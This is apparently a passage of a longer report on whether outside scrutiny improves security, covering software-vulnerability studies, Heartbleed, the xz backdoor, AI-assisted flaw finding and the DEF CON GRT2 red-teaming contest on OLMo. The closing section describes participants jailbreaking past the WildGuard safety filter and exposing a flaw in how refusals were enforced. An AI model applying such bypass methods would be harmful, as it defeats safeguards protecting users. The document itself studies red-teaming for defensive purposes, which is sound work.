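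Meneely and Williams knew of such alternatives. Shin, Meneely and Williams (2011) later studied the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, using measures of code complexity, code changes and developer activity. They reasoned that complex code is hard to understand and test, and that frequent or large changes can introduce vulnerabilities. Measures of all three kinds were correlated with vulnerabilities. According to Meneely, a model combining them could find 71% of Firefox's known vulnerabilities by picking out 11% of its files.

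That result helps someone decide where to look first, even if the cause is unknown. Developer activity alone gave rougher predictions. Meneely trained a model on PHP and Wireshark and applied it to the kernel, where it flagged 9.5% of the files, including 48% of the vulnerable ones. But a good predictor need not be a cause, just as hospitals have many doctors and many sick people, and removing the doctors would not make the patients healthier.

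### Reviewers and what they miss

Code reviewers are closer to the outsiders who examine AI models. In many projects, someone other than the author has to read a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) examined whether having more reviewers helped in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The study covered 159,254 code reviews, 185,948 recorded changes and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release.

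Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. They call this counter-intuitive. Reading a file seems unlikely to put a flaw into it, so the correlation probably arises because people ask for extra reviewers when a change is difficult or touches something sensitive. A file that changes often also collects reviewers over time, and each change is another opportunity for a mistake. Adjusting for size removes neither effect. Reviewers may also take less care when they know that others will check the same change, but the correlation can't show whether that happened.

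Meneely and colleagues also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. They conclude that reviewers' lack of security experience is a key risk, along with their unfamiliarity with the people they work with. The finding about experience fits Wheeler's condition that reviewers must know what to look for, although experienced reviewers may also have worked on different kinds of file.

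A later study, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), avoids part of the problem by looking only at changes that contained a vulnerability. It compares reviews that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, a related operating system. The comparison therefore measures reviewers' success rather than the number of flaws in the code. Nine features of a review helped to distinguish the two groups. Given one randomly chosen review from each group, a statistical model using 18 features would rank them correctly 91% of the time.

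Reviewers were less likely to notice a vulnerability in a change that involved more files and directories, and more likely to notice one in a bug fix. Surprisingly, developers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the earlier finding about security experience, because a person can review thousands of changes without learning to recognise an attack. Projects may also give their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes. The study can count a vulnerability as missed only if someone found it later, so it leaves out those nobody has found yet.

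Review may work better for ordinary bugs than for vulnerabilities. In *A Security Perspective on Code Review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) cited earlier evidence that projects which reviewed more of their code had fewer bugs after release, but wrote that nobody knew how effective review was at finding security problems. People often notice an ordinary bug because the program does something wrong, whereas a vulnerability may go unnoticed until someone tries to misuse the program. If the same is true of AI models, many reports of wrong answers don't show that outsiders are also finding the behaviours that only a skilled attacker would bring out.

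Chromium's reviewers also differ from the good-faith contributors in the AI argument in that they look at one change at a time, before release, and its author can usually explain its purpose. An outsider with a set of weights gets the finished model all at once. The 2021 result suggests that finding flaws is harder this way, since even reviewers with an explanation did worse when they had more to review.

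### Found flaws and existing flaws

A more basic problem with the studies of the kernel and Chromium is that researchers can count only the vulnerabilities somebody has found. Meneely therefore calls files without a known vulnerability "neutral" instead of safe. Good scrutiny should raise the share of vulnerabilities that people find, so a well-examined program can have more of them on record than a poorly examined one.

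A program can have more reported vulnerabilities than another and still be safer if more people have searched it for flaws. Suppose one program has 40 vulnerabilities, and the few people who examine it find 10, leaving 30 for attackers. Another has 20, and the many people who examine it find 18, leaving 2. A researcher who had only the reports would see more vulnerabilities in the program that more people examined, and might conclude that the extra searchers had made it less secure.

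Popularity makes vulnerability counts harder to interpret, because popular programs attract more contributors, good-faith searchers and attackers, and often have more features and therefore more code that could contain flaws. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) repeated an earlier study of whether a program's popularity is related to its security, using more sophisticated methods and a much larger set of PHP packages. Popular packages often have more reported vulnerabilities, but the researchers caution that, because they observe only reported problems, this relationship may in some cases be no guide to security itself.

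*Linus's Law* (Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of unequal searching by using static analysis tools, which scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it. These tools apply the same checks to every file, however many people have read it. In seven popular Java projects, files with more contributors had more programming flaws, much as in the kernel. The researchers also found no correlation, across almost 100 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, between the number of flaws and the number of forks, which are copies that other users make to work on the code themselves. They concluded that they had found no evidence for Linus's Law.

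This design fixes one problem but creates others. Such tools detect many flaws that are useless to an attacker, and they miss many useful ones. The number of forks is also a poor measure of scrutiny, since people can copy a project without reading any of it, and careful readers may never make a copy. And if outsiders mostly find subtle faults that no automatic tool can detect, a study that uses such a tool to count flaws will miss their contribution.

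A better test would plant the same flaws in several copies of a program and assign a different number of people to search each copy. Then nobody could choose to search the more popular or more troublesome copy, and the researchers would know what there was to find. The studies of old project records lack these controls, so their repeated failure to confirm Linus's Law is weak evidence against it. They do show that having many contributors doesn't guarantee security.

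### Open and closed programs compared

These studies all cover only open-source software, so they can't show whether publishing a program's code makes the program more secure than keeping the code secret. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed, and matched them by purpose as far as he could, such as the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer. He took their published vulnerabilities from a US government database as it stood in January 2009, and searched vendors' websites and other sources by hand to see which vulnerabilities had patches four weeks later.

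Four of the pairs illustrate how little the type of licence predicts.

| Purpose | Closed package: vulnerabilities (share unpatched) | Open package: vulnerabilities (share unpatched) |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7: 74 (66%) | Firefox 2: 167 (20%) |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 23 (65%) | Thunderbird 1: 110 (5%) |
| Web server | IIS 5: 83 (48%) | Apache 2: 80 (26%) |
| Office software | Microsoft Office 2003: 99 (4%) | OpenOffice 2: 19 (21%) |

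Firefox had more than twice as many published vulnerabilities as Internet Explorer, and Microsoft Office had five times as many as OpenOffice. Such counts are a poor measure of the programs' security because they also depend on each program's size, age and appeal to people looking for flaws. Schryen therefore paid more attention to how reports accumulated over time. In 12 of the 17 packages, reports arrived at a fairly steady rate, with no clear difference between open and closed software. He read this as support for Rescorla's claim that the rate of discovery stays constant for long periods. He also cited work by Ozment and Schechter on OpenBSD, where vulnerabilities present in the code from the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, even though anyone could read the code.

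Schryen found no statistically significant difference in severity either. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical package's median vulnerability scored 5.7 for open software and 6.8 for closed. Highly severe vulnerabilities made up 30% of the total in the typical open package and 46% in the typical closed one. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. But with only 17 packages, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference, so his data are compatible both with no difference and with a real advantage for open software.

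The median open package had 17.6% of its vulnerabilities unpatched, compared with 30.4% for the median closed one. Closed packages varied much more, from 4% for Microsoft Office to 66% for Internet Explorer, while no open package exceeded 26%. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy mattered more than whether the code was open, although open development seemed to prevent "extremely bad" patching. His clearest example is Microsoft, which patched nearly everything in Office but left about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in its browser and email program unpatched. Microsoft prioritized severe vulnerabilities. In Internet Explorer, those it patched had a median severity of 9.3, compared with 5.0 for those it left unpatched.

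Six of the nine closed packages came from Microsoft, so the figures for closed software largely reflect one company in the 2000s. Apple left only 7% of the vulnerabilities in its operating system unpatched, and Oracle left 13% of those in its database. A different choice of companies could have reversed the comparison. This weakens any general claim about closed software but supports Schryen's point about policy.

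Schryen's comparison also doesn't measure how many people examined each program. He records who was *allowed* to read the code, and assumes only that openness increases the number of reviewers. For AI, his results suggest asking how a developer handles reports as well as whether it releases its weights, because a developer with an open model can still ignore outsiders.

### Who reports vulnerabilities

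In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (2021), Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues studied the people who find flaws in four large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, PHP, the web server Apache, and Mozilla's software, which includes Firefox. They point out that their study concerns the reporters in Linus's Law, unlike the earlier work by Meneely and Williams on developers. From advisories, bug reports and other public records, they identified at least one reporter for 4,756 vulnerabilities, about 84% of the total on record. They found 2,193 reporters, of whom 2,060 were individuals and the rest teams or organisations.

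A minority of the people who reported vulnerabilities made most of the reports. In the Linux kernel, 28% of reporters accounted for 72% of reports, and in Mozilla's software 22% accounted for 78%. Reporting was more even for Apache, where 41% accounted for 59%. But in the Linux and Mozilla projects, about half of those who reported a vulnerability in any given year had never reported one to that project before. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that projects depend both on a core of dedicated searchers and on many people who contribute only once or twice.

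Most of the individual reporters seem to have inspected the code without helping to write it. Only 35% had ever contributed code to any of the four projects, and only 39% had filed an ordinary bug report. This is some of the best evidence for the part of Raymond's argument that matters most for AI, because it shows that people who don't build a system can find serious flaws in it, and keep doing so for years. Each project also had a mostly separate group of reporters, with only 83 of the more than 2,000 finding vulnerabilities in two or more projects. Many of the most productive reporters concentrated on one kind of flaw. Of the 18 people or teams with more than 20 reports on the Linux kernel, 13 had made over half of their reports in a single category.

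We would expect this specialisation if searchers with different skills find different flaws. It also means that there can be few suitable searchers even when there are an enormous number of users. Alexopoulos and colleagues argue that a project's popularity and number of developers are poor guides to how many people are looking for vulnerabilities. They give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that went unnoticed in widely used encryption software.

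Many of the reporters were professionals. Mozilla's own staff and affiliated volunteers reported a third of the vulnerabilities in its software, and Google and the Chinese company Tencent were the largest outside sources of reports. For the Linux kernel, fewer than 10% of reports came from inside the organisation behind the project, and Google, Red Hat and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 were among the main sources. Companies that depend on Linux have a strong reason to pay people to examine it. Reporters received bounties for at least 27% of Mozilla's vulnerabilities, and perhaps as many as 55%, but for at most 2% of the kernel's.

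In practice, "many eyes" meant at most a few hundred people a year for each project, many of them supported by an employer. An open-weight model might attract similar support if large companies build products on it, but it might get very little if it has many casual users and no such companies.

The study includes only people who found flaws, so we don't know how many searched without success, or how much work an average report took. It also covers four of the largest and longest-lived open-source projects, with no closed ones for comparison. The reporters may have found these flaws because they could read the code, but outsiders also report flaws in closed programs.

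### What another searcher adds

Bug bounties show in more detail how results change as more people search, because each programme has a starting date and keeps a record of its payments. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on the bounty website HackerOne, using data from the end of 2013 to February 2016.

Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined slowly. Across all 35 programmes, the weekly number of discoveries was roughly proportional to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. Under this formula, the rate in week 10 is about 40% of the rate in week 1, and by week 100 it is about 16%. The running total grows as t^0.6, so the first 100 weeks produce about four times as many discoveries as the first 10. Some programmes didn't follow this pattern. Twitter received reports at an almost constant rate, and activity at the Russian social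 network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

Individual searchers ran out of finds much faster. The team's model assumes that each further discovery is less likely than the previous one by a constant factor β, but the data differ somewhat from this pattern. Within one programme, the frequency of a person's k-th discovery fell roughly as k^(−1.85), so second discoveries were about 28% as common as first ones, and twentieth discoveries about 28% as common as tenth ones. If β were a constant 0.8, for example, twentieth discoveries would be only 11% as common as tenth ones. Most people stop after one or two finds, but a few continue for much longer than they would if the factor were constant. Reports of open-source vulnerabilities are similarly concentrated among a few people.

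By contrast, the total number of discoveries in a programme grew slightly faster than the number of researchers. Maillart and colleagues estimate that it was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. Doubling the number of researchers would therefore multiply discoveries by about 2.14, which is 7% more per researcher. Their stated uncertainty of 0.03 in the exponent gives a range of 2.10 to 2.19 for this multiplier. Ten times as many researchers would make about 12.6 times as many discoveries.

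This result looks stronger than theory predicts, since under the detection formula each new searcher has less to find than the last. But Maillart and colleagues compared programmes with different software, rather than adding researchers to a single programme. An organisation that has more flaws or pays more will attract more researchers and receive more reports, so part of the relationship probably exists because flaws attract researchers. The data also come from payment records, which seem to omit anyone who searched and found nothing. If every researcher in the data found at least one bug, the total will almost inevitably rise with the number of researchers. The exponent is good evidence that programmes with many researchers had not run out of bugs to find, but a company can't use it to predict what its next hundred recruits would find.

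The study also does not show that more searchers make a system safer. It counts discoveries regardless of severity and does not measure what attackers could still find. The rewards do suggest that discoveries became more expensive. A programme's total payments grew roughly as k^1.27, where k is the number of discoveries, so twice as many discoveries cost about 2.4 times as much.

Maillart and colleagues still make a good case that outsiders add something a company's own staff can't easily replace. They advise companies to keep recruiting new outsiders instead of only trying to retain the best performers, and criticise Uber for using its bounty programme partly to select people to hire.

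The companies did not have to publish their source code to run these bounty programs. Twitter, VKontakte and Uber invited people to attack services that those people could mostly examine only from the outside. The bounty data therefore support the claim that more good-faith searchers find more flaws, but not that a company must release everything to attract them. The data also leave open how many important flaws in an AI model searchers can find only with its weights.

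The researchers also shifted their attention to new programmes. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports each, according to the team's simplest regression, though older programmes lost less than younger ones. Researchers have good reason to move, because they are more likely to find easy flaws in a new programme. A company that runs a website loses little if they leave after it has fixed the worst flaws. But if people who study AI models do the same, they will move on to each new release while many users are still running the old one.

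## Case histories from open-source software

Individual histories can help explain why a particular flaw went unnoticed and what people did once someone had found it, which counts of contributors and reports can't. Heartbleed was an honest mistake in a program that almost nobody examined. The xz backdoor was sabotage by someone who had spent years earning the trust of a maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a project and publishes its releases. Since 2025, people using AI models have reported so many flaws in open-source code that some maintainers can't keep up.

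### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that many websites relied on in 2014 to protect their connections. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student who worked on it as a volunteer, wrote a new feature. As The Register (2014) explained, he forgot to check the size of a received message, so an outsider could obtain data that happened to be in a server's memory, such as passwords. An experienced colleague approved the change without noticing the fault. The change entered the public code on the last day of 2011 and reached users in a March 2012 release.

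Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April 2014. By then the flawed code had been public for 27 months. In *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier said that thousands of large companies used the code for free, but none took the time to review it after its release. He thought the mistake should have been obvious in retrospect. If he is right, the flaw lasted so long because few people looked, not because it was hard to see.

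The public learned of Heartbleed on 7 April, according to Digital Trends' *Here's how the Heartbleed bug scurried into the hearts and minds*. Digital Trends counted 11 people behind OpenSSL, a core team of four and seven other developers, only one of whom worked on it full-time. Donations usually came to about $2,000 a year, and the foundation behind the project had other income, though never more than a million dollars in a year. Steve Marquess, who managed the money, said the real mystery was why a few overworked volunteers hadn't missed such a bug more often. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, later said that in Heartbleed and similar cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

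Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* gives an economic explanation. Secure encryption code is a public good, so a company that pays for an audit also protects every other user, including its competitors. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. The article suggests that an audit costing one or two million dollars might well have prevented Heartbleed.

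A defender of Linus's Law can fairly reply that the law applies only "given enough eyeballs", which OpenSSL didn't have. But that reading makes the law much less useful, because users of OpenSSL had no easy way to know how few people were reading the code. Its popularity may have led them to assume that many were.

Schneier dates Mehta's discovery of Heartbleed at Google to around 21 March 2014, and researchers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently about two weeks later. Schneier called this an odd coincidence. The timing also bears on Rescorla's argument that reporting a flaw does little good unless someone else would soon have found it. If Mehta had kept quiet, Heartbleed would have stayed hidden for only about two more weeks.

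OpenSSL's developers had a corrected version ready on the day of the announcement, but users were not yet safe. Schneier explains that website owners had to install the new version, then replace their encryption keys and obtain new certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity. The keys had to be replaced because attackers might already have copied them, and the update would not make those copies useless. Some attackers were quicker than the owners. According to eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later*, Canadian police announced on 16 April, nine days after the disclosure, that they had arrested a 19-year-old student over attacks on the country's tax agency. The article's writer had estimated in 2014 that fixing Heartbleed would cost more than $500 million in total, though he accepted that the true figure may never be known.

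In April 2014, after Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a three-year fund to prevent similar failures in OpenSSL and other essential projects. The fund would pay for key developers to work full-time, security audits and test equipment, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014). eWeek reported that it raised $5.5 million, about 1% of the writer's estimate of the repair bill. People also began to read OpenSSL much more closely and soon found other problems. Raymond was right that readers find flaws in open code, but in this case they didn't read it closely enough until after a disaster.

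### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of open-source file compression tools included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. In 2022 several other accounts complained on the mailing list that the project was moving too slowly, and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. These accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and in hindsight they look like part of the same plan. Jia Tan took on more and more of the work and became a co-maintainer with the power to publish releases. The person or group behind the name has never come forward.

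Jia Tan used that power in early 2024. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reported that versions 5.6.0 (late February) and 5.6.1 (9 March) both contained a backdoor, hidden code that gives an outsider secret access to a system. This one threatened SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. Most of the malicious code sat in the public project, disguised as test files. But a part needed to make it work existed only in the packaged releases that people downloaded, so someone who read only the public code would have seen nothing wrong.

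Andres Freund, who develops the database software PostgreSQL, discovered the backdoor while looking into something else. He is not a security analyst, as Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes. He noticed that SSH logins on test versions of the Debian operating system were using a surprising amount of processing power, and traced the problem to xz. At first he suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. On 29 March, about five weeks after the first malicious release, he told a public security mailing list that the backdoor came from the project itself (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

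In the same message, Freund wrote that the person who made the changes was probably directly involved, because they had discussed supposed "fixes" on several mailing lists. Other people acted within hours. Ivan Delalande (2024) replied three hours later that recent changes to the Linux kernel involving the same person should get extra scrutiny. Linux distributors withdrew the bad versions or issued replacements. The damage was limited because most users had not yet installed the malicious versions. Linux Compatible reported that most of the affected systems were very new or received updates continuously. Slow adoption had left websites exposed to Heartbleed, but here it protected people, since an update can contain an attack as well as a fix.

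Supporters of openness can point out that Freund traced the slow logins to their cause because he could inspect the code. If the program had been closed, he could only have reported the slow logins to the vendor, which might have given the report a low priority. Raymond claimed this advantage for users who have the source code. After Freund published his findings, anyone could check them and look for other work by the attacker.

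Critics can point out that the attack also depended on openness. The project accepted help from a stranger whose identity nobody had checked, and Collin, who was short of time, had good reason to welcome it. A company can hire a saboteur too, but it usually knows who its employees are and can have a second employee check their work. Raymond noted that volunteers select themselves, but this also lets saboteurs join, and for two years Jia Tan's contributions looked much like anyone else's.

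The more Freund's discovery depended on luck, the less credit openness deserves for it. He wasn't auditing xz, and he might never have investigated if the backdoor had slowed logins a little less. Nobody knows how long it would then have taken someone else to notice. The case shows that one curious person with access to the code can stop a very serious attack, but not that such a person will usually turn up.

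Someone who noticed strange behaviour in an open-weight AI model would find it harder than Freund did to trace its cause, because there is no readable code behind it. Even a fully open model has a problem like the one with xz's packaged releases. Readers who find nothing wrong with the published training data and code can't be sure that these produced the published weights unless they repeat the training.

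### AI models as searchers

Few people examined OpenSSL because reading code is slow and somebody has to pay for it. AI models have made the search much cheaper. One early success came from Big Sleep, a system Google built to look for unknown vulnerabilities. In July 2025 Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped identify a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database program. It said that only attackers had known about the flaw and that they were about to use it. Google's analysts had intelligence about the planned attack, which helped guide the search. Rescorla's doubt about the value of finding flaws doesn't apply to a case like this, since the attackers already knew about the flaw. In August 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had reported its first 20 vulnerabilities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source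 Software*.

Meanwhile, maintainers were also receiving worthless machine-written reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source program and library for transferring data over the internet. He puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion (*curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg, 2026). In July 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports to curl were "AI slop", Stenberg's name for worthless text that a model had generated and the sender had not checked. Only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Stenberg had previously considered curl's bug bounty a success because it had brought in 81 real vulnerabilities since 2019 for a little over $90,000, but the project ended it on 1 February 2026. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes him on the "serious mental toll" of handling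 reports that took a long time to disprove.

However, AI tools were already producing useful results for people who took more care. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, wrote that his team had worked through 809 possible problems that two such tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found in curl. About 120 (15%) were real, and the team fixed them. Many of these were probably ordinary bugs, so the figure isn't comparable with the 5% for vulnerabilities.

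The worthless reports then more or less stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that the reports had been mostly very good since March, when curl went back to accepting them through HackerOne. He could tell from their wording that senders had used AI for almost all of them. The share that described a confirmed vulnerability had risen to 15 or 16%. People from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told him they were seeing the same trend.

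The work increased even though the reports had improved. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). In the first half of 2025 it had received about two a week. Combined with the shares above, these figures imply that genuine vulnerabilities went from about one every ten weeks to about one a week. The number of other reports roughly tripled, and each took longer to dismiss because it was detailed and plausible. Stenberg wrote that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his working hours.

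### From finding to fixing

The largest published record of AI-assisted discovery comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model withheld from the public because of its ability to find and exploit flaws. Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), counted 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in those projects. A message published the next day by Openwall (2026) gave the number Anthropic had reported and the number maintainers had fixed. The later figures below come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

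| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In just over five months, maintainers fixed 532 of the reported flaws, or about three a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 more a day. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. At about three fixes a day, the maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

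That sum probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Some projects publish a fix without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Maintainers may decide a flaw isn't worth fixing. They also often have 90 days before the details become public, so many of the recent reports were not yet overdue. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic points out that its count doesn't guarantee that many have.

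Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic often sends it to one of six outside security firms, which try to reproduce it. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this share includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at their request, so those maintainers had to check the flaws as well as fix them.

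*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a May scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code. The scan produced five claimed vulnerabilities, of which Stenberg's team confirmed one. Curl is unusually well tested, so the share may be different for other projects. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg later complained that AI models often came up with strange combinations of curl's options that did something unexpected but that nobody was likely to use. He wrote that treating these as vulnerabilities made work for the maintainers without protecting any users.

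Stenberg reports that a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a serious flaw in curl and reported it on 15 September, and that the curl team confirmed it within hours. The team shortened their release schedule by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 lesser vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Only two earlier flaws since 2021 had been rated this severe. Curl's previous release had fixed nine vulnerabilities, so the two releases together fixed 31, compared with the 81 that the bounty had brought in over about six years.

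Other observers have questioned the account given by Anthropic, which sells the models involved. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that data in which almost nothing had been patched looked "fishy", and objected that the company expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic's dashboard now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that others can later check that the company hasn't changed the details. The security company VulnCheck looked at findings whose details were public and noticed that several projects seemed to have released a patch before Anthropic's report arrived. Aisle had found one of these flaws, in OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

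Such overlaps are common now. Stenberg receives very detailed duplicates, and Anthropic had to lower some of its November totals because many findings turned out to be the same bug. We would expect this if many searchers use similar models. Each new searcher then adds less, but reports matter more because an attacker with a similar model would probably find the same flaw. Stenberg made this point in April, writing that it was probably a good time for "the bad guys" to use the same tools before projects could fix everything.

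In 1997 Torvalds thought finding a bug was harder than understanding it. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress on software security now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what AI had found. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. Organisations that repair their own code with paid staff did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks.

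Smaller projects had to protect their maintainers. Curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In October it also gave up coordinated disclosure for most flaws. Stenberg says reports of low or medium severity now go straight to a public page, where anyone can help assess them. He hopes more people will share the work, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. Having more people look for flaws therefore left curl less protected against attacks on its minor ones, although it also fixed far more of them than before.

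AI can also help with repairs. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reported that a Google system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with human researchers reviewing every patch before submitting it. These fixes are useful, but few compared with the number of findings. In March 2026, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to help maintainers turn findings into fixes, according to *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026). This is more than twice what the Core Infrastructure Initiative raised after Heartbleed, though the number of flaws is also far greater.

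More money for maintainers will not update copies of their software that they don't control. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company that had found an old, vulnerable copy of curl's library on its Windows machines and wanted his help updating it. He couldn't help because another company's application had installed the file, and whoever built that copy would have to replace it.

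### From famous cases to AI models

An attack like the one on xz is less likely with an open-weight model, because outsiders normally can't change the version that its developer publishes. But anyone can publish a modified copy, and users then have to decide whether to trust whoever published it. The curl team received a flood of reports but could fix most of the flaws because they were discrete bugs. A model developer that received as many reports of complex safety problems might have no comparable way to clear them.

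We can't tell from these cases how often open scrutiny works. People remember Heartbleed because readers of the code missed it for so long, and the xz backdoor because someone caught it just in time. Hardly anyone writes about a flaw that a volunteer noticed in its first week, and nobody can write about a backdoor that is still hidden. Curl's figures are more complete, but curl is hardly a typical project, because its team is exceptionally careful and its leader publishes almost everything.

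## Public contests to find flaws in AI models

In a public contest, a developer or its partners invite outsiders to find flaws in a particular AI model, usually for prizes. Contests are the closest thing to an experimental test of the argument for open models, because the organisers know how many people took part, how long they had and what they submitted. The organisers can also count the people who found nothing, who don't appear in records of software vulnerabilities or bounty payments.

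### Generative Red Team 2

In August 2024, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, had two days to find flaws in OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had combined it with WildGuard, a model that screens requests and answers for harmful content. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part in the contest, called Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2), and wrote 200 reports. Unless people shared reports, at least 295 submitted nothing. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Several of the paper's authors worked for the institute or judged the reports, so they were partly assessing their own work.

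The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's "defined intent and scope". To make that scope public, the institute wrote a new model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious to be true. Under this definition, a dangerous behaviour that the model card already describes is not a flaw. The judges asked whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

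According to a prize-winner's account published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one of the card's claims was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer doesn't disprove that. If the model refuses exactly 95% of such questions, a tester who asks 20 will get one failure on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time. With 200 questions, 20 failures would be strong evidence against the claim, since chance would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

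Most of the hackers had come to get past WildGuard with jailbreaks, and they reported single prompts that had worked. The judges' most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave one example of a known type of failure without showing that the failure was systematic. During the first day, the judges introduced two levels of payment, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then produced so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of that day.

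One security engineer adapted well to these changes. He first submitted single jailbreaks, was annoyed when the judges rejected them, and went on to demonstrate broader failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

The CSET researcher won the prize for the best single submission by focusing more on OLMo's model card than on the model itself. The card said OLMo was suitable for all common uses, which could be taken to include legal advice. The researcher asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and it described their contents as if they were real. The judges asked for 20 different prompts instead of the original eight, and accepted the report once the researcher supplied them.

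The institute responded by changing the model card to say that the model was not meant to replace professional advice. This did not change the model's behaviour, so it protects only people who read the card and follow it. The institute already had a separate document ruling out legal advice, which the participants had not seen. The researcher had real evidence that the model invented laws, but part of the winning discovery was that two of the developer's documents disagreed.

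The reports also led the judges to a fault in the software around the model. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. The judges had expected a stricter setting, and a fixed refusal would have been safer. This was a discrete bug of the kind Linus's Law covers. Although OLMo was among the most open models in the world, the participants could not have found the bug by inspection, because nobody had told them how OLMo and WildGuard were connected.

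McGregor and colleagues don't say how many of the 200 reports they accepted. The payments could cover between about 20 and 110 successful reports, depending on the mix of $50 and $500 awards. They do say that participants found jailbreaks the institute's safety programme had not accounted for, and that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard would benefit. This fits Bengio and colleagues' view that outside scrutiny mainly improves later releases.

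### The cost of judging

Each report in GRT2 made a small scientific argument that judges had to check. The judges came from the institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, with help from two companies and volunteers. They screened reports for obvious problems and fully reviewed only those that passed. Even so, they spent much of the event explaining what a good report looked like. McGregor and colleagues believe the contest would have failed without these conversations.

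They give no figure for the cost, but it may well have exceeded the prizes. If each report took two hours of somebody's time, including discussion and resubmission, 200 reports would take 400 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $20,000, nearly three times what the participants received.

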